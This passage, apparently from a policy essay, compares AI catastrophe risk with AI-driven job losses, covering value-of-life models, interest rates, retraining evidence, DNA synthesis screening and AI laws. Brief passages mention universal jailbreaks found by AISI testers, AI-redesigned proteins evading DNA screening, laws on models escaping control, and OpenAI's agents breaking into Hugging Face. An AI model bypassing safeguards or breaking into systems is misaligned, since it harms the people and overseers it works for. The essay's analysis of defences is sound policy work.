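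That gap comes mainly from the different values placed on being alive in each model, and little of it comes from different growth and discount rates. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That would make sense if an American who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this multiple makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If Growiec and Prettner had also valued a year of life at 6 years of consumption, the acceptable risk would have been about 16%. The 0.28% limit is therefore weak evidence that society should accept almost no danger.

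Their estimate of what safety is worth holds up better. They combine a 1% chance of immediate extinction with a 1% chance that an initially safe AI causes extinction after 50 years. Even with a risk aversion of 1, they find that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove both dangers. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 25%. Valuing a year of life at 6 years of consumption would lower it only to about 20%.

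The reason is that extinction would take away every future year, including the very rich ones that AI could bring. But the 10% is the most that complete safety would be worth, and nobody knows whether any amount of money could buy complete safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their result supports spending more, but working out how much more would require an estimate of what the money would achieve.

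### When the worst case decides everything

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if they are very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster a hundred times less likely, expected deaths shrink with each increase, and the worst cases add little to the total. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only half as likely, expected deaths grow fivefold each time, and the total has no limit. Statisticians say that probabilities that fall this slowly have a fat tail.

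Weitzman thought that people with little data have to give more weight to extreme outcomes, which makes the tails of the probability distribution fatter, because they are unsure both of the most likely outcome and of how far reality could stray from it. He combined this with a standard measure of well-being, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. When γ is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people reduced to a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people reduced to a hundredth. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" says that with a fat enough tail, the expected value of protecting future consumption becomes infinite. He didn't think people should spend everything they have on safety, but he concluded that the result of such an analysis depends heavily on how it treats the worst cases.

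Forecasts about AI show a similar pattern. Forecasters' answers implied roughly a one-in-six chance that, by 2031, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. If such an event killed 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be about 170. A 0.08% chance of 800 million deaths means 640,000 expected deaths. The larger disaster is about 200 times less likely but adds nearly 4,000 times as many expected deaths.

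William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the dismal theorem holds only under special conditions. It assumes, for example, that people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of losing everything. In practice, people accept small risks of death for modest benefits, such as when they drive to a restaurant. Robert Pindyck added in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if there is a limit to how bad the worst case can be, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

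Unlimited potential gains can also justify reckless choices. In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in return for immediate infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing. That is a good reason to limit both the gains and the losses. Even then, extinction would be an enormous loss without counting any future generations, since 8 billion people would die.

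The probabilities are harder to defend. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model "completely made up", and Growiec and Prettner describe their four probabilities as rough guesses. Even a tiny made-up probability could outweigh any ordinary problem if someone can always invent a large enough disaster. Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't solve this, because a government that ignores a danger in effect treats its probability as zero.

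A break-even calculation at least shows how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. The experts' estimate of 0.08% for slow progress is about ten times the basic break-even figure of 0.008%, and their estimate of 1% for rapid progress is 130 times that figure. A tenfold error is easy to imagine, since the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project differed by a factor of more than 160. The case for putting catastrophe first is therefore much stronger if AI progress is rapid.

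Economists also disagree about discounting, which means giving less weight to harm the later it comes. Discounting matters little for deaths before 2030, since a rate of 3% reduces their weight by only 11% over four years. It matters much more for extinction, because most of the loss lies in the distant future. With a risk aversion of 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner find that an AI takeover would be worthwhile even if it were certain to end in extinction, as long as extinction was at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 1%, that minimum rises to 613 years.

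Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate, assuming infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, lowering the discount rate raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives.

### What interest rates show

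Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be better evidence than a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued in an online post that expectations of either explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract lenders. In its simplest form, the relationship is

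r = ρ + γg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion, g is expected growth in consumption, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1%, risk aversion at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate would be 3%. If investors were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Real rates have been far below that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reported a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 and took it as evidence that AGI was not coming soon. By 2025 the rate was about 2.5%. According to Chow and colleagues, low rates could mean either that such AI is decades away or that investors are badly underestimating it.

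The argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) depends on growth raising interest rates, which earlier research had not always found. The paper provides new evidence from inflation-linked bonds and from forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. In both, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But no country in the data has ever grown by 30% a year, so the relationship might not hold for AI-driven growth that fast.

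Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will matter less to people in the future. But if it brings new goods, such as a cure for a disease that can't be treated today at any price, a dollar could be worth more later, and people would want to save for them.

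Another objection is that workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more and put the money in safe government bonds, which would push interest rates down. The economist Caleb Maresca has a model in which people gain or lose differently from AI. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Low rates could therefore be consistent with both explosive growth and mass displacement.

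Maresca had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where people compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. Maresca can get high or low rates by changing the assumption about how people respond to AI, so the level of rates is weak evidence of what investors expect.

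Changes in rates when AI news comes out may be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bonds around the dates of 30 major AI model releases by leading companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns investors get on these bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. The falls came mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

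In the simplest model, the average fall in yields would mean that investors expected consumption to grow by 0.05 percentage points less each year, or thought an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, was 0.1 points less likely each year. Andrews and Farboodi point out that yields could also fall because AI makes government debt safer or gives wealthy people more to save. The evidence also isn't very strong. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant over 15 trading days on each side of a release, but not over 30. More than half of the releases came in 2025, and many of the periods overlapped.

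Even if the simple formula is right, economists can learn very little from interest rates about the risk of a catastrophe by 2030. A 1% chance of extinction spread over four years would raise real rates by only about 0.25 percentage points. Bond yields often move that much within a few weeks for ordinary reasons, such as a surprising inflation report. Investors also have little reason to bet on extinction, since they could not collect if they were right.

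## Which harm should be acted on first?

The smaller risk is sometimes the better one to act on first. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 100 units, and spending another billion dollars on it would reduce that harm by 1%. A second risk has an expected harm of 20 units, and the same money would reduce it by 25%. Spending the money on the second risk would prevent 5 units of harm instead of 1. A government also needs to know how much warning it will get, whether it can repair the damage afterwards, and how much it is already doing.

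By these tests, preventing an engineered epidemic is the most urgent task, because the defences take years to build and one of the cheapest still has many gaps. Once the harm has begun, governments can do much more about job losses than about an epidemic, provided the systems for paying people are ready.

### Policies for lost jobs

Karger and colleagues asked survey respondents about policies as well as forecasts. The retraining plan would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years to cover training, career advice and moving costs. Expanded unemployment insurance would pay people displaced by automation 75% of their former salary for up to 18 months. A universal basic income would give every adult $1,000 a month, and a job guarantee would offer anyone a federal job at $15 an hour or more. The table shows economists' median forecasts of each policy's effect. For two of the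 policies, the forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses.

| Policy | Effect on US labour force participation in 2030 | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.5 to +1 point | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | None | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income | −2 points | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | +1 to +2 points | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists liked retraining best, although they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. If AI progress is rapid, they expect retraining to add about 2.76 million people to the labour force. That would offset less than a third of the 3.5-percentage-point fall in participation they expect by 2030 in that scenario. Some worried that AI might improve faster than people could retrain.

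Unemployment insurance and a basic income are mainly meant to protect people's incomes, so participation is a poor test of them. A worker who had earned $60,000 a year and stayed out of work for 18 months would receive $67,500 from the expanded insurance. That is most of the $84,000 such a worker typically loses, but much of the loss comes later, from years in a worse-paid job, so the plan also includes insurance against lower wages. The basic income would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of American GDP, and most of the money would go to people who hadn't lost a job.

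The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends relying on unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states. Under ordinary unemployment insurance, nobody has to prove that AI caused a layoff. The version in the survey would require that proof because it covers only people displaced by automation, and companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Neither version would do much for graduates who never found a first job, and they seem to be the people AI has harmed most so far.

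### What retraining has achieved

Retraining has a weaker record than economists' support for it suggests. The best evidence comes from a trial that Mathematica, a research company, ran for the US Department of Labor. Between November 2011 and April 2013, it randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three groups. The first could use only the basic services open to everyone, the second could also get intensive help from staff, and the third could get funding for training as well.

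Help from staff raised earnings by $3,300–7,100 over 30 months, or 7–20%. Access to training seemed to add nothing. But the programmes funded training for only a minority of their customers, and many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, so the trial could have missed a benefit. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), the results might also have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding.

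Other federal programmes have done no better. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a randomised trial from 1987–1992 that found no significant gain in employment or earnings. In a separate scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade, participants were still earning slightly less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. That comparison wasn't randomised, so participants may have had worse prospects to begin with.

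Training for particular industries has worked much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that select low-wage applicants and prepare them for better-paid work in a chosen industry. Earnings rose by 12–34%. Because the programmes select their applicants, the results may not apply to everyone who loses a job, and Jacobs warns that such programmes may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

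Recent studies disagree about whether federal retraining programmes move people into occupations less exposed to automation. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees with similar people who received only help with their job search. Among workers from occupations exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed work. But *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined 23 million records from 2017–2023 and found that such moves were rare and that many people went back to their old field.

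Jacobs and Canedy measured exposure by how routine the work was, while Hyman and colleagues measured it by how much of the work AI could do. A call-centre worker who became a machine operator would be safer from AI but still in a routine job. Jacobs and Canedy found the best results in employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships.

The programmes in Mathematica's trial spend $1.8 billion on about 7 million people, or roughly $260 each. The plan in the survey would offer about a hundred times as much per year. More money would probably help, but only if there were jobs for people to move into. Retraining is therefore likely to work best when displacement is slow, which is also when the harm is smallest.

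### Defences against attacks

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check the customer and the sequence before shipping an order. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan from a think tank that supports mandatory screening, argues that this is the best place to stop an engineered epidemic. Almost anyone trying to build a virus needs synthetic DNA, whereas most laboratory equipment has so many innocent uses that an order reveals little.

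ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an estimate that 20% of nucleic acid synthesis orders go unscreened. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen. Both can be true if large companies fill most orders. The share of suppliers that screen matters more here, because an attacker can choose a small supplier. IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to its shared office without anyone asking questions.

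IFP modelled an attacker who has to choose a supplier, may give up for fear of being caught, and may try again after a refusal. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference. The benefit grew rapidly once the share passed 50–60%, and IFP recommends a target of 80%. The result depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, because even high coverage will not stop attackers who can easily find out.

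The screening software also has to work. Researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and some screening tools missed them. After developers updated them, the tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that ranked as the greatest concern in computer tests, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

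British researchers estimate that mandatory screening would bring the United Kingdom £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost, or a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. The estimate depends on how likely an epidemic is, which nobody knows. But screening would still be worthwhile if the researchers had overestimated the benefits threefold.

Testing by outsiders has also made AI models harder to misuse. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. By December 2025 they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. Every model it tested was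 still vulnerable, though, and a few hours of expert work might deter a curious amateur but not an organised group.

Software patches, which repair flaws, can prevent cyberattacks if people install them in time. The WannaCry malware hit British hospitals in 2017, about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the main flaw the malware used. Many computers still didn't have the patch, and faster patching by hospitals would have prevented much of the disruption. Patches can't help when attackers exploit a flaw before the software's maker has had time to fix it, which Vamvakidis and Wu say now happens in most cases.

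DNA screening looks like better value than most job programmes, but its benefits are harder to measure. Researchers have tested retraining on thousands of people in randomised trials. They can test whether screening software catches an order for dangerous DNA, but they can't measure how many epidemics screening prevents.

### Time to prepare and chances of repair

Governments usually have time to respond to job losses, since layoffs and hiring appear in monthly figures. In March 2020 the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. It chose a flat sum partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't quickly calculate a share of each person's former pay. Many people still waited weeks for their money. Updating those systems now would be a cheap way to prepare for mass job losses that may never come.

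Defences against an epidemic take much longer to put in place. President Trump ordered a new DNA screening policy in May 2025. The White House issued it in November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and it will not take full effect until October 2027. Vaccines can also arrive too late for many people. IFP notes that poor countries waited more than two years for enough Covid-19 vaccine, even though that was the fastest rollout in history. A deliberate epidemic might also come without warning.

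A financial crash can also happen quickly. Central banks can lend to struggling banks within days, but by then it is too late to make those banks hold more capital. Central banks already have enough warning to act, because they can see how much AI companies are borrowing, even if they can't predict when prices will fall.

Nobody can bring back people who die in an epidemic, whereas a government can replace much of the income that displaced workers lose. But it may choose not to, and some of the harm lasts even if it does. After the 2007–2009 recession, American unemployment took about six years to fall from 10% to 5%. The displaced men in the Pennsylvania study still had higher death rates after twenty years. Economic disruption is therefore easier to repair on the whole, but not for everyone it affects.

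### What governments already do

The main laws on advanced AI deal almost entirely with physical harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, including a model helping someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act will cover much the same dangers from January 2027. A similar law in Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

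Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their most capable models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other risks to society, which could include economic ones, but unemployment and market crashes are not among the four.

AI developers can sensibly focus on physical harm while public institutions handle economic disruption. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a virus, but it can't know how many claims staff an insurer will dismiss after buying the model. Public institutions already have ways to monitor and respond to economic disruption that don't depend on new AI laws. Labour ministries pay unemployment benefits and run training programmes. Central banks test whether banks could survive a crash, and they can cut interest rates when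 unemployment rises. Since 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers to state whether automation, including AI, is a reason for a mass layoff.

Existing protections against economic harm have gaps. Unemployment insurance excludes most people looking for their first job, and financial regulators have less control over private credit funds than over banks. But closing these gaps would mostly mean extending institutions that already have money, staff and legal powers.

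Far fewer people work on DNA screening than on economic stability. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, so another 50 would more than double the total. The Federal Reserve alone employs more than 20,000. This comparison overstates how neglected biological attacks are, since police, intelligence services and public health agencies also try to prevent or contain them. But those agencies can't check a DNA order that the supplier never screened.

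According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new American policy applies only to recipients of federal funding for life sciences research. They will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers that screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The rules also cover benchtop machines that print DNA. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. But companies and individuals without this funding can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them and cover every supplier.

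Other countries are moving in the same direction. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP spoke to one German supplier that had already adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

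### Does talk of extinction crowd out jobs?

Mollick worries that warnings about extinction leave people no attention for nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated risks including job losses, bias and misinformation.

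The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

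This is good evidence that one set of headlines doesn't make people stop worrying about jobs, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature that spends a month on AI-enabled weapons can't spend the same month on unemployment insurance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, notes that they leave open how such talk affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make its documented harms less visible.

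Frontier AI laws cover weapons but not jobs, which seems to support the crowding-out argument. But the laws are evidence of crowding out only if lawmakers would otherwise have done more for workers, and there are other reasons to leave jobs to labour ministries. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about critics' claim that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts money to AI and draws attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the alarm, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

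Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported the view that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more.

Polls suggest that more people worry about jobs than about extinction. In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they were concerned AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The questions differed, and both polls came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the gap may have changed. Public concern is a poor guide to which harm is larger. It is more useful for judging what a government can get through a legislature, and an AI safety campaign that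 ignored jobs would leave out the concern that more voters share.

### Measures that reduce both harms

Some protections against physical harm also protect the economy. Preventing an epidemic prevents the recession that would follow, and the British estimate for DNA screening includes both benefits. Backup systems that keep hospitals and payment networks running during a cyberattack would save lives and money. Requiring a person to approve AI decisions in hospitals would catch some errors and preserve some jobs, although it would make the work slower and more expensive.

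Slower deployment could help with both harms by giving workers more time to adjust and governments more time to extend DNA screening and repair software. But the effect depends on what slows down. If employers adopt AI more slowly, fewer people lose their jobs, but criminals can still use the same models. If developers delay a dangerous model or give defenders access to it first, attacks become harder, but companies can keep replacing staff with the models they already have. The calls to pace AI development described earlier are mostly about developers.

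The main cost of delaying AI is that its benefits would arrive later. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect yearly growth to be 0.8 percentage points above their overall forecast. Losing one year of that extra growth would reduce output by about $260 billion, which is equivalent to 19,000 deaths if each is valued at $13.7 million. With rapid progress, the forecast risk of catastrophe amounts to 340,000 expected American deaths, so a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by about 6%. If output stayed equally far below its previous path for four years, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 22%.

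Nobody knows whether a delay would reduce the danger that much. A delay could even increase the danger if less careful developers used the time to catch up. It could also lead to deaths by holding back new medicines, and this calculation leaves those deaths out.

A sudden slowdown could also cause the financial crash that governments want to avoid. If a government gave no warning before stopping new models from going on sale, investors might sell their shares in AI companies and lenders might refuse to renew the companies' loans. If it announced a gradual slowdown well in advance, companies would have time to cancel projects before borrowing for them. Slowing down will become more expensive as companies borrow more.
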